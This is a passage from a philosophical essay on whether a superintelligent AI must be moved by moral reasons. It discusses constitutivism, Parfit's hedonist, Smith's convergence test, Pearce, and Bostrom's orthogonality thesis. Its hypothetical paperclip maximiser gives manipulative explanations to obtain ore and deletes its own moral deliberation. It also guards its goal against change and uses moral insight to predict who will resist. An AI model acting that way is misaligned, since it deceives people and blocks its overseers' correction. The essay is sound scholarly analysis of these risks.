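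Enoch thought that such an answer would be a problem for constitutivists, since the standards of agency would then give us a reason to abandon them. Silverstein disagrees, because a norm doesn't lose its authority by giving us a reason to stop being subject to it. Suppose agency aimed at pleasure. People who chase pleasure too deliberately often miss it, so the standards of agency might give a tired man a reason to stop deliberating and go to sleep. Those standards would apply to him again when he woke up.

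Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when it is asked from the outside, by a being that isn't an agent. In his view, only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. A squirrel does nothing for a reason, so we shouldn't ask what reasons it has. Nor does a sleeping man have a reason to wake up, even if he is late for work. Enoch can say that a shmagent has reasons for shmaction, but we could equally say that rocks perform "ractions" and that constitutivists have failed to explain the rocks' reasons for them.

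Paakkunainen doubts that only agents can sensibly ask whether agents have any reason to be agents. We can imagine a being that never acts but is good at theory. It understands what an agent is and what a reason is, and it reads Enoch's article with interest. It can ask the question without having any use for the answer, just as a person who will never have children can study whether parents should vaccinate theirs.

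She also thinks Silverstein is too quick to infer what the answer depends on from who is asking. Suppose you must lose a game of chess to keep your home. You are a chess player asking about your next move, but your reason to play badly comes from your need to keep your home, not from the rules or aim of chess. Similarly, the answer to an agent's question about what to do might depend on something other than the standards of agency, and assuming that it doesn't means assuming that constitutivism is true.

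Paakkunainen's own defence is that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. We can explain why some objects are red by how their surfaces reflect light, without finding a further red thing that makes them red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why agents have reasons even if there is no prior reason to be an agent. This is a good answer to the charge that constitutivism must fail. But constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give us reasons when those of the food-stealing game don't, and Paakkunainen acknowledges that her argument doesn't explain this.

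If she is right, Enoch's objection leaves the Kantian derivations, and the gaps in them, where they were.

### A machine that never asks

Ferrero and Silverstein defend a theory about the source of our reasons. Neither discusses artificial minds, so testing their replies on the paperclip maximiser extends their arguments beyond what they wrote.

The simplest maximiser never evaluates whether the number of paperclips is a reason to do anything, so it is a good candidate for a shmagent. Unlike Yudkowsky's machine with the trapdoor, it has no reasoning that would lead it to the moral conclusion if uninterrupted.

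Ferrero and Silverstein both doubt that a shmagent could resemble an agent for long. Ferrero illustrates this with an old joke. A man explains the telegraph as a very long dog that barks in Boston when someone pulls its tail in Springfield. Asked how a radio works, he says it is the same, but without the dog. Ferrero suggests that Enoch's shmagent is just like an agent, but without the agency. Silverstein thinks that such a being would at best be like a *wanton*, Harry Frankfurt's name for a creature that is moved by its desires but has no view about which of them to follow.

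They may be right about a human being who lost the capacity to respond to reasons. His life would probably fall apart. But the maximiser's resemblance to us doesn't depend on that capacity. Anyone who wants steel has to mine the ore before smelting it, keep the furnaces hot and pay the suppliers. A machine that predicts and plans well will do these things in much the same order as a mining company would. Agents and shmagents are systematically similar in this respect because both have to get things done in the same world, though Ferrero sees no basis for expecting such a similarity. A wanton that can plan this well is much more dangerous than one that can't, such as a squirrel.

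The resemblance might even extend to conversation. Suppose the maximiser explains itself because it has learned that people then sell it more ore. Unlike the parrot, it produces explanations for their effect. Ferrero might reply that it is pretending to give reasons, and that anyone who pretends is an agent. But then agency requires only choosing outputs for their effects, which the maximiser can do without ever questioning its goal or giving any weight to people's deaths. If he instead says that agency requires real sensitivity to reasons, the maximiser isn't an agent, and the argument from inescapability doesn't apply to it.

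On this second answer, the maximiser is not a counterexample to the restricted claim, which covers only rational agents. Silverstein can add that it has no reasons to act at all, so it ignores none when it dismantles a city. The inhabitants have excellent reasons to stop it, as they would with a flood, but morality does not bind the machine. Silverstein's constitutivist therefore can't agree with a moral realist who says that the machine is acting wrongly whether or not it can care.

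This also limits what we can learn about other minds from the inescapability reply. Ferrero's argument shows that whoever asks for a reason to act is already an agent, which is true whether every capable mind asks for reasons or only one in a billion does. Similarly, everyone who calls a helpline has access to a telephone, but the calls don't show how many households have none. To find out how many capable minds deliberate in Ferrero's sense, we would have to know something about how minds come to exist and what their builders or environments select for.

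We couldn't solve the problem by arguing the machine into agency either. Ferrero doubts that there can be reasons to opt into agency, because nobody is there to act on them until the change is complete. He notes that children become agents gradually, through browbeating, inducement and simple arguments. Perhaps a training process could do something similar for a machine. But only its builders would have had reasons to start the process, and the machine would have become an agent without an argument convincing it that it should.

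Paakkunainen's example of a being that is good at theory also suggests that a machine might follow a moral argument and correctly conclude that agents have a reason to spare the city, just as we can work out a chess player's best move without wanting either side to win. The machine would accept the conclusion about agents but not that it applied to itself, and it wouldn't be moved at all. If it also had a separate planning system for making paperclips, it could use what it had learned to predict which inhabitants would resist.

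Finally, suppose that we build a maximiser that does ask what it has reason to do, and that Korsgaard is right about what follows. While it deliberates, it is bound to value the people in its way. It may also foresee that thinking about them will lead it to make fewer paperclips, and consider deleting the part of itself that asks such questions. It would then face Silverstein's question as an agent, and if Korsgaard is right, the answer is presumably that it shouldn't delete that part. But it could still do so, just as a man can drink a third martini when he knows he should stop at two. If it does, it acts badly once, and the argument can't bind it afterwards because it is no longer the kind of agent to which the argument applies.

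## The realist claim that some goals are contrary to reason

Korsgaard's argument may not apply to a machine that deletes the part of itself that asks for reasons. Many moral realists would say that the machine still has a reason to spare the city. On their view, reasons don't come from the nature of agency, so the machine has this reason whether or not it meets Korsgaard's or Velleman's definition of an agent.

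An *objective reason* is a fact that counts for or against doing something, whatever the agent wants. The fact that a saucepan could scald a toddler is a reason to move it out of her reach, even if the cook doesn't care. Realists often compare such reasons to evidence. A wet pavement is a reason to believe that it has rained, even for a man who has bet on a dry day and doesn't want to believe it. If fully rational agents give objective reasons the weight they deserve, a sound moral argument that draws attention to those reasons will move every fully rational agent, as the restricted claim says.

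This relies on a thick definition of rationality, and Achmiz could complain, as he did in 2013, that realists have built their conclusion into it. To show that goals can be irrational at all, realists need an example of a goal that we would call irrational without appealing to morality.

### Parfit's hedonist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave an example of a goal he considered contrary to reason. He imagined a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

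Suppose that on Sunday this man has to choose between an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday and a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows exactly how much the operation will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. He still chooses the operation, because on Sunday he doesn't care about the pain that will make him scream on Tuesday.

Parfit thought this pattern of concern plainly irrational. The man has made no factual mistake, and his preferences on Sunday don't contradict one another. If he is still irrational, a goal can be contrary to reason without resting on a false belief or an inconsistency, and Hume was wrong to put no limits on what a rational agent might want for its own sake. The man harms only himself, so Parfit's argument doesn't rely on a moral premise.

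How much this example helps against the paperclip maximiser depends on what is wrong with the hedonist. One explanation is that he cares about pain but makes an arbitrary exception, since nothing about Tuesdays could justify it. But the maximiser makes no such exception. It values paperclips equally every day and never cares about suffering.

Another explanation is that agony, because of what it is like, gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Parfit defended this view at length in *On What Matters* (2011). If it is right, a man who didn't care about his own future agony on any day of the week would also be indifferent contrary to reason, although he draws no arbitrary lines. The view is therefore more useful to the realist, but the hedonist's case supports it only for a person's own pain. The maximiser presumably feels none, so the realist has to add that the inhabitants' pain gives it a reason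 too. Many people will find that addition obvious, but it doesn't follow from the hedonist's case.

### Describing the eccentric in full

Street asks only that people's values cohere, so she has to respond to the case of the hedonist. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that philosophers had described such people in too little detail. Street thought that once we fill in the details, we can accept that a perfectly coherent eccentric has the reasons he thinks he has.

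In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell summarised the two ways Street filled in the details of the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the operation, and on Tuesday he would do anything to cancel it, so his Monday self has to plot against his Tuesday self, perhaps by locking the door and hiding the key. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. We may well object to what he does on Monday, but partly because it looks like cruelty to another person, which complicates a case about pure irrationality.

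In the other version, the man's preferences never change, so he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street, who calls him Indy, imagines him noticing the pain but staying calm, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, choosing to have his pain then seems sensible.

Chappell replied that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. Suppose somebody locks Indy in a dungeon where he can't tell what day it is. One morning he finds that pain no longer bothers him, and he infers from this that it's Tuesday. His indifference comes before his belief about the day. He has an ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer, not a preference about Tuesdays.

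To test the real thing, Chappell kept the experience the same on both days and offered a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give the man the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it will also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays would pick the intense suffering, so if Indy picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent, and Street has not defended the man in Parfit's example. If he picks the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable. Either way, genuine indifference to future Tuesdays "seems (intuitively) as irrational as ever".

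The dungeon case shows that a calm Indy tells us little about Parfit's hedonist, but Street doesn't have to give up her conclusion. She can say that the man who picks the intense suffering has a reason to pick it, provided that he understands what is coming and none of his other values count against it. Chappell's argument stops at the word "intuitively". He has described a man whom nearly everyone will call irrational, and he has nothing further to say to someone who understands the description and disagrees.

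Street might add that we all hate pain on every day of the week and our intuitions reflect this, so we find it hard to imagine anyone who doesn't. A realist can answer that we also find it hard to imagine someone who doubts that 2 + 2 = 4, and that this doesn't make arithmetic true only for creatures like us. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives us a way to check which intuitions about goals to trust.

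### Smith's test of convergence

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) proposes a test of desirability that doesn't depend on examining a single case. Something is desirable if everyone would want it once nothing about their beliefs or desires was open to criticism. Smith hoped this test would provide objective reasons without adding any strange, non-natural facts.

As Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains, Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options vividly and choosing effective means. Smith added that she isn't depressed or apathetic, and that she tries to make her desires as coherent and unified as she can. None of this mentions morality. The test is then:

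p is desirable in circumstances C if and only if, for every possible agent m, if m is fully rational, m would want p in C.

Smith needs a convergence that couldn't have failed to happen, so it must include every possible agent. He imagines that all actual people want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree only by luck, because there could have been people who all wanted something else. Agreement among the agents who happen to exist would therefore leave morality relative to them.

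Smith's argument that rational people's desires would converge starts from the way people reason about ethics. We compare our judgements about cases with general principles and revise each in the light of the other. Someone who believes that a thing is desirable but doesn't want it is less coherent than she could be, so rational people who change their beliefs about what is desirable will tend to change their desires too. Smith expected better arguments to make everyone's beliefs about what is desirable converge, and therefore their desires. He pointed out that moral arguments often produce agreement, that they have ended disputes which once looked hopeless, and that many of the remaining disputes involve people who aren't reasoning well.

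Smith doesn't expect everybody to like the same drinks. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there. Our tastes count as part of our circumstances, and fully rational agents can agree about what to do in each set of circumstances.

Sobel thought this a good answer about drinks, but he borrowed a distinction from Allan Gibbard to show its limits. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to like it. The first preference is a *taste* and the second is an *ideal*. Smith's convergence would require rational agents to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ones. For example, a woman may want to always dress well, even if she stops feeling like it, without thinking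 that people who don't share this ideal are immoral or irrational.

The maximiser treats paperclips as an ideal rather than a taste. It doesn't want its future self to make staples, even if that self would prefer them. We treat sparing the city's inhabitants as an ideal in the same way, so making both sides more consistent gives us no reason to expect agreement. If paperclips were only a taste, everybody might agree that someone with that taste should indulge it, but then they would be agreeing that the maximiser should dismantle the city.

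Sobel also found the historical evidence weak. Many arguments that produced moral agreement contained errors, relied on religious authority, or succeeded because the people who might have objected could not. Others worked because both sides already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith needs agreement among all possible agents, however different they were to begin with. Sobel remarked that treating agreement among actual humans as enough would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". The relevant evidence would be cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic alone, and he thought Smith had provided none.

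To explain why he gave up this argument, Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a coherent utilitarian, who wants to bring about the most welfare, and Shcanlon a coherent contractualist, who wants to act on principles that people could justify to one another. Smith can't say that whichever of them started from false moral premises reasoned badly, because he had defined the moral facts by what ideal reasoners converge on and so can't use those facts to decide who the ideal reasoners are. In the book he had tried to blame such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he couldn't say what either is without assuming who had reasoned badly. He credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath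 with raising this problem, which helped lead him to his later theory about ideal agents.

The convergence requirement also means that a single fully rational dissenter would count against the existence of moral facts. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes this point with Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no need to avoid hurting people outside his organisation. If he could be fully rational, then fully rational agents don't all converge on not hurting people, and by Smith's test we should doubt that there are any moral facts. Gibbard's Caligula would serve equally well as an example. On most theories, morality just fails to move a fully rational villain, but on Smith's, the mere possibility of such a villain means that morality doesn't bind anyone.

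On Sobel's reading of Smith, nobody has any reasons without convergence, so a woman who learned that some possible rational agent disagreed with her would have no reason to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream she likes. Sobel found this hard to take seriously, and did not see why a preference needs everyone's agreement to give *her* a reason. Smith had already argued that a preference she merely happens to have is arbitrary, and that arbitrary things have no authority. But a Humean thinks reasons come from exactly such preferences, so Smith's argument only restates the disagreement.

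A realist like Parfit can avoid the veto by saying that agony gives us reasons whether or not all rational agents would agree. On this view, the criminal is simply wrong. But the realist can then no longer use such agreement as an independent test, and has to say whether Shinger or Shcanlon sees the reasons correctly.

### Starting beliefs and goals

A commenter on LessWrong raised a better argument for the realist. Rational people prefer simpler theories when the evidence doesn't favour either side, so the commenter asked why they shouldn't also prefer simpler goals, without arbitrary exceptions. The commenter gave Parfit's hedonist as an example of someone who doesn't prefer simpler goals.

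The question is awkward for anyone who thinks that rationality is silent about goals but not about beliefs. As the two observers at the barrel showed, Bayes's rule doesn't supply a reasoner's first beliefs. Suppose a man has eaten bread every day of his life. He compares two theories: A, that bread always nourishes, and T, that it nourishes until next Tuesday and poisons everyone from then on. If E is the evidence of all his past meals, Bayes's rule says:

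P(A|E) / P(T|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|T)] × [P(A) / P(T)]

Both theories predicted every past meal perfectly, so the fraction in the middle equals 1. If he started by thinking T 99 times as likely as A, he still thinks so after 10,000 loaves. When next Tuesday passes without deaths, he can switch to a theory that predicts them on the following Tuesday. He is consistent and calculates correctly, but we still call him irrational because he makes an exception for future Tuesdays without a reason. The realist asks why we should be more lenient with a man who makes the same exception in what he cares about.

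The man who fears bread keeps making false predictions, while the hedonist correctly predicts how much his operation will hurt. This is a natural way to distinguish them, but it is less decisive than it looks. We call the first man irrational today, before we can check his prediction about next Tuesday. His past failures count against that prediction only for people who already expect the future to resemble the past. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* describes possible minds that think simpler theories are *less* likely to be true, and no neutral argument would change their minds. If we may still call such minds unreasonable, the realist may say the same about some goals, and we can't object merely because he, too, lacks a neutral argument.

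The two cases still differ, because almost every goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs. A hedonist, a saint and a paperclip maximiser all need to know whether bread is poisonous, so each has a reason, by its own standards, to want sensible starting beliefs. No final goal is similarly useful to all of them. Hallquist granted that minds with very odd starting beliefs would probably not evolve, or survive for long as AIs. A mind with sensible beliefs and an odd goal may survive well. This difference explains why everyone has an interest in the rules for belief, though a realist can insist that being useful isn't what makes a belief reasonable.

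Even if the realist is right about this, a preference for simple goals is a poor argument against the maximiser. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short and contains no exceptions, whereas most people care more about their children than about strangers, and also care about keeping promises, fairness, beauty, and not being bored. By the standard used to condemn the hedonist, our goals look much worse than the machine's. A realist who wants the opposite verdict has to say that some simple goals are better than others because of what they are about, which brings us back to agony.

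### Whether an ideally rational agent would weigh everyone's interests

David Pearce, whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, tried to argue from one's own pain to everybody's. He was responding to *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong guide by crazy88 and a co-author, which defines normative decision theory as the study of what a perfectly rational agent with infinite computing power would choose. In one of its examples, Jane is deciding what to order in a restaurant. A good chef might make her a fine monkfish and a bad one a terrible monkfish, but any chef can make an edible hamburger. Ordering the hamburger is therefore better for her than ordering nothing, whether the chef is good or bad.

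Pearce, a vegan, objected in the comments to treating Jane as a model of rationality. The cow had a much stronger interest in not becoming a hamburger than Jane had in eating one. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. An ideally rational agent represents the world accurately.
2. The world includes facts about what it is like to be each creature in it, such as how a frightened cow feels.
3. Jane seems to herself to be the centre of the world only because natural selection made her that way, and because she has direct access to nobody's experiences but her own.
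4. An ideally rational agent would correct for this illusion, and would give every creature's preferences weight according to their strength.

Pearce didn't think he was asking Jane to be more moral. He compared the cow to Jane in 40 years' time. If she empties her pension fund to pay for a holiday, most people will call her irrational, although she can't now feel what it will be like to be old and poor. She can't feel what the cow feels either. Pearce asked why being unable to feel it should excuse her in the cow's case but not in the pension case.

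A participant called IlyaShpitser answered that rationality is only accounting. We check whether an agent has maximised its *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, but we don't get to choose what goes into it. On this view, someone whose utility function leaves out the cow may be a bastard without being irrational.

Suppose the hamburger is worth 2 to Jane and −50 to the cow. By her own utility function, Jane should order it, because 2 is greater than 0. Pearce would add up both interests, get 2 − 50 = −48, and conclude that she shouldn't. But as the guide explains, a common kind of utility scale represents only how the differences between one agent's outcomes compare. If we multiply all of Jane's numbers by 100, they describe the same preferences, but the total becomes 200 − 50 = 150. Another commenter asked whether we can compare utilities across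 agents at all. Pearce has to say that some experiences are more intense than others, whatever numbers we use. That is plausible for a cow in a slaughterhouse and a woman choosing her lunch, but it comes from a view about consciousness rather than from decision theory.

Someone called khafra responded to the pension example by saying that we could divide agents differently and accuse the left hand of theft when it catches a coin that the right hand threw. We treat a whole person as one agent, he argued, because people can do things that hands and momentary selves can't, such as make and keep contracts. He also asked what mechanism would make an agent consider another creature's preferences when planning. Natural selection gave humans one, since people who cared about their relatives left more descendants, but nobody has given one to a paperclip maximiser. Pearce replied that this was a pragmatic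 standard that would have let slave-owners leave their slaves' wish for freedom out of their calculations.

Khafra seems to be explaining why some agents care about others, while Pearce is asking whether the rest are making a mistake. Pearce's use of the pension also depends on the verdict that Jane is irrational to neglect the old woman she will become, whom she doesn't care about. Street would question that verdict. If Jane is irrational, then Parfit's hedonist is too, and someone who defends the hedonist can also defend Jane's holiday.

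Yudkowsky, who said he had once held a view like Pearce's, disputed the idea that anyone who knows what agony is like must be moved by that knowledge. He thought that pain seems to demand relief from everyone because part of what we notice when we feel it is our own urge to make it stop. When we imagine another mind that fully understands pain, we imagine that it has this urge too. But a paperclip maximiser could understand pain without having the urge.

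Another participant pointed out that the discussion was mixing ethics with two questions about minds: whether anyone can feel anguish without wanting it to stop, and whether anyone must feel anguish to know all the facts about it. If the answer to both is no, an agent could know everything about a cow's fear without feeling any, and so without wanting to help.

Pearce had some evidence on the pleasure counterpart of the first question. He said that drugs can separate bliss from desire, so that a person feels wonderful and wants nothing. He meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's explanation, which ties the apparent value of happiness to motivation, but it also weakens his own position. If someone can be in bliss without wanting anything, it is unclear why merely understanding another creature's bliss should make an agent want to produce it.

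Suppose Pearce is right that complete understanding requires feeling the other creature's pain, and that nobody can feel such pain without wanting it to stop. An agent that ran a perfect copy of a cow's terror inside itself would then want the copied terror to stop, but it could achieve this by switching off the copy. Similarly, a surgeon who felt every cut might become gentler, but he might also leave surgery or take a painkiller before each operation. Pearce's claim that no point of view is special is meant to rule out this escape, since the cow's own terror is as real as the copy. But an agent could accept this and still care only about the copy. Pearce has to say that such an agent has a reason to care about the cow's terror too, which is what he set out to show.

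A participant called notsonewuser used himself as an example. He wrote that he enjoyed burning ants and agreed that it was wrong, but that he would refuse an offer to rewire his brain so that he could feel what the ants felt. Pearce could call that irrational, but notsonewuser didn't see why he should be rational unless he already wanted to be. Pearce answered that anyone who aspires to be an ideally rational agent must aspire to represent the ants' experiences as faithfully as the facts of physics. The paperclip maximiser has no such aspiration. It needs only a model of the inhabitants that is good enough to predict where they will run, and it would refuse the rewiring as it would any other change that reduced its output.

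## The reply that intelligence does not require full rationality

Pearce was arguing about ideally rational agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended his orthogonality thesis against moral realists by pointing out that a machine could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational. He allowed that moral facts might motivate every fully rational agent.

### Intelligence as skill

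Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph, on which each point represents a logically possible agent. According to the orthogonality thesis, possible agents fill more or less the whole graph. Either a brilliant AI or a dim one could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

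The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple agent may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is logically possible. He notes that people who knew how to make a machine superintelligent might still find it hard to give it the goal they wanted.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and even if nobody could fully understand them without acting on them. An agent with "impeccable instrumental rationality" might still lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for a complete understanding of the moral facts. Similarly, he argues that Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, may be irrational but can still be a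 superb planner.

A tone-deaf engineer may similarly design the best concert halls in the country. He can calculate how sound will travel from the stage to the back row, measure whether a violin is out of tune, and predict which listeners will wince. He can't hear a wrong note himself, but this doesn't make his halls any worse. The maximiser may have a similar gap about morality.

Bostrom uses such a thin definition because he wants to work out what different kinds of system would do, and he thinks instrumental rationality is the most relevant concept for this. A bank manager who hears that a gang plans to rob her vault can decide whether to move the money by finding out how good they are with locks, without settling whether robbery is contrary to reason. Bostrom agrees that it can matter whether a system's behaviour is morally justified, but he warns that such questions shouldn't make us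 overlook systems that fail our moral standards and are still very powerful.

He suggests three ways of predicting what a superintelligent machine would want. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And whatever its final goal is, it will usually have reason to stay in existence and to stop others from changing that goal. None of these predictions depends on whether the goal is sensible, so the paperclip maximiser will guard its processors even if paperclips are worthless.

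Bostrom made almost the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He allowed that "rational" may have a thick sense in which a paperclip maximiser could never count as fully rational, but added that the machine could still be superb at reasoning about means. Someone who believes the restricted claim, that a sound moral argument would persuade or move every rational agent, can accept all of this.

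### Beliefs that motivate

John Danaher had argued in his doctoral thesis for a theory on which moral facts are constructed directly from the basic elements of instrumental rationality. If that theory is right, even Bostrom's thin notion of intelligence may have some morality in it. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a blog post of 3 April, complained that Bostrom had not really argued for his thesis. He had asserted that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, and then defended this against objections. Danaher set out the first objection roughly as follows:

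1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act on accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that there are final goals it can't have.

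As it stands, the conclusion is only about what is likely. It could be true even if one superintelligent machine in a million wanted nothing but paperclips, and one such machine would be enough to support the orthogonality thesis. To contradict the thesis, the first premise would have to be that every agent above some level of intelligence has accurate moral beliefs.

Danaher thought the second premise was the weak one, because Hume and his followers deny it. In their view, a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom agreed that the Humean theory would support his thesis but didn't want to depend on it. He therefore described three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own.

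The first is that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. A maximiser could believe that it is wrong to dismantle a city, feel some reluctance, and go ahead because it wants the iron more. Danaher doubted this because he thought that a moral belief gives an agent a decisive reason, so if such beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly. But a decisive reason doesn't always produce a decisive motive. A smoker may be certain that he has a decisive reason to stop and still buy another packet. We can call him irrational, but Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent could have that sort of failing.

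A different criticism came from a commenter on *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a LessWrong reading group that discussed Bostrom's book in November 2014. The commenter accepted the Humean theory and saw no reason for Bostrom to avoid relying on it. The commenter argued that we can measure a motive's strength only against an agent's other motives, so saying that other desires could always outweigh it amounts to saying that the Humean theory is close enough to the truth. This seems right about behaviour. But avoiding reliance on Hume still helps Bostrom, because a realist who rejects Hume's theory of motivation can't reject the orthogonality thesis on that ground alone.

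Bostrom's second suggestion is that an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. In 2012 Danaher found this puzzling, because he considered accurate beliefs part of intelligence. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, dated 27 July 2014. There he compared the suggestion to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal's genes survive, whether or not they are true. A machine might similarly get what it wants without believing the truth about everything. Danaher noted that many people reject Plantinga's argument, and that an AI's designers would presumably want it to have true beliefs. He still thought Bostrom's claim was hard to defeat, because it requires only that intelligent machines might lack true beliefs on certain subjects.

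Bostrom doesn't need an argument as controversial as Plantinga's. The maximiser needs accurate beliefs about iron ore and about how people will react when it starts dismantling their city, but it doesn't need a view on whether their protests are justified. The first premise of the objection is therefore plausible for metallurgy and psychology, but it extends to morality only if moral truths are useful to every agent or if a general ability to find truths would reveal them anyway. Danaher listed moral beliefs alongside scientific and prudential ones, but gave no separate argument for them.

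The third suggestion is that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Natural selection gives some idea of how this could work, since it has no beliefs but produced the eye, which is a better camera than most engineers could design. Danaher objected that Bostrom had merely restated his thesis here, because he had said only that such a system would support the thesis if someone could build it to pursue any given goal. The objection is fair, because an example like natural selection shows that a process can solve hard problems without beliefs, but not that anyone could direct such a process at whatever goal they liked. In 2014 Danaher said he had a hard time imagining an AI of this kind but guessed it was possible.

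### A "dubious definitional game"

Danaher's second objection in 2012 was about thick definitions of rationality. He suggested, on behalf of Parfit and others, that an intelligent, rational agent can't sustain certain preferences or certain combinations of beliefs and desires. If so, not every goal is compatible with great intelligence. Bostrom had replied that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, whatever Parfit might mean by "rational". Danaher called that reply "a dubious definitional game".

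He suspected Bostrom of defining intelligence so that nothing could count against Bostrom's own thesis. The following year, Achmiz similarly suspected his opponents of defining sanity to suit their conclusion.

A definition isn't a trick if it leaves the disputed question open. Suppose a doctor defines "fit" as being able to run ten kilometres in under an hour, and then claims that some fit people eat nothing but chips. Her definition is fine, but if somebody shows that nobody can run that far that fast on only chips, she can't save her claim by pointing out that the definition doesn't mention food.

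Danaher thought Bostrom was making this mistake. In his view, if Parfit's example works at all, it works because nobody very skilled at prediction and planning could stay indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Danaher has a point so far, since this is a claim about what comes with the skills Bostrom lists, and Bostrom can't answer it by listing them again.

However, Danaher didn't show that the skills and the indifference are incompatible. He suggested that the hedonist's indifference might conflict with his other desires, with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday, or with some axiom of choice that requires a person to care about his future self. But Parfit's hedonist has no false beliefs or conflicting preferences. His indifference would violate the axiom, but an agent can predict and plan well without accepting it. Danaher concluded that we have "no idea" whether anyone could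 create a superintelligent agent with this indifference, and won't know until someone does.

Yudkowsky discusses thick definitions in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article he edited with others (last updated February 2025). He imagines a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy. He thinks it makes no practical difference whether we call this machine intelligent or its ends reasonable, because withholding either word from the paperclip maximiser doesn't make it any less powerful. This is a good reply to someone who would exclude the maximiser by definition, but it doesn't address Danaher's suggestion that planners with unreasonable goals would plan less well.

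Elsewhere in his article, Yudkowsky says the orthogonality thesis should be true in practice, and not because of how anyone has "sneakily defined" the problem. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we could work out how to make enormous numbers of them without forgetting to eat or do scientific research. His test compares a superintelligence that makes paperclips for pay with one that wants nothing else. If the second could stay devoted to paperclips only by having a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and if this blind spot also made it a worse engineer, then the strong form of the thesis would be false.

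The test separates two claims a realist might make about the machine that wants only paperclips. The first is that it fails to see something important, and the second is that this failure makes it less capable. Bostrom can accept the first, as we might agree that the tone-deaf engineer is missing something. But he has to reject the second, at least for machines that are supposed to be superb at everything else.

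Danaher didn't repeat his charge in 2014. He explained that philosophers sometimes use "rational" to judge a person's motives, and would call a man irrational for wanting above all to count every blade of grass in the world. Economists usually don't judge motives, and would call the man as rational as anyone else if he ranks his aims consistently and acts on the ranking. Danaher placed Bostrom closer to the economists, except that Bostrom's intelligent agents must also be very good at getting what they want.

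Danaher's one remaining major objection was the one about beliefs that motivate. He was inclined to accept some version of it, but he thought the arguments against moral realism and internalism were good enough to leave the matter uncertain. Given how much damage a superintelligent machine could do, he recommended proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. People treat a gun as loaded for the same reason. This is sensible safety advice that even a convinced moral realist could follow, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

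Danaher had also noticed in 2012 that intelligence might change an agent's goals without improving them. Education often teaches people to question their own projects, and if nothing really matters, a sufficiently intelligent machine might find this out. Danaher didn't claim that nihilism is true, but he thought that if it is, the machine could have any aim, since no aim would be more rational than another. An optimist therefore has to show that intelligent machines would come to agree on morality, not just that they would come to agree.

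### Armstrong's argument from what could be built

Bostrom mostly answered objections, while his colleague Stuart Armstrong tried to supply the missing argument. In a note at the start of *General purpose intelligence*, an early draft on LessWrong, Armstrong said he wanted to challenge philosophers who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. He would count the paper a success if it forced them to argue for this assumption instead of treating it as the default.

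In *General Purpose Intelligence*, published on LessWrong in March 2013, Armstrong acknowledges that his topic is related to moral realism but sets realism aside. He does so because philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter, while his own question, which motives people could actually put into an AI, is mainly empirical. He also hopes that looking at machines will help show which agents a moral argument could persuade. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

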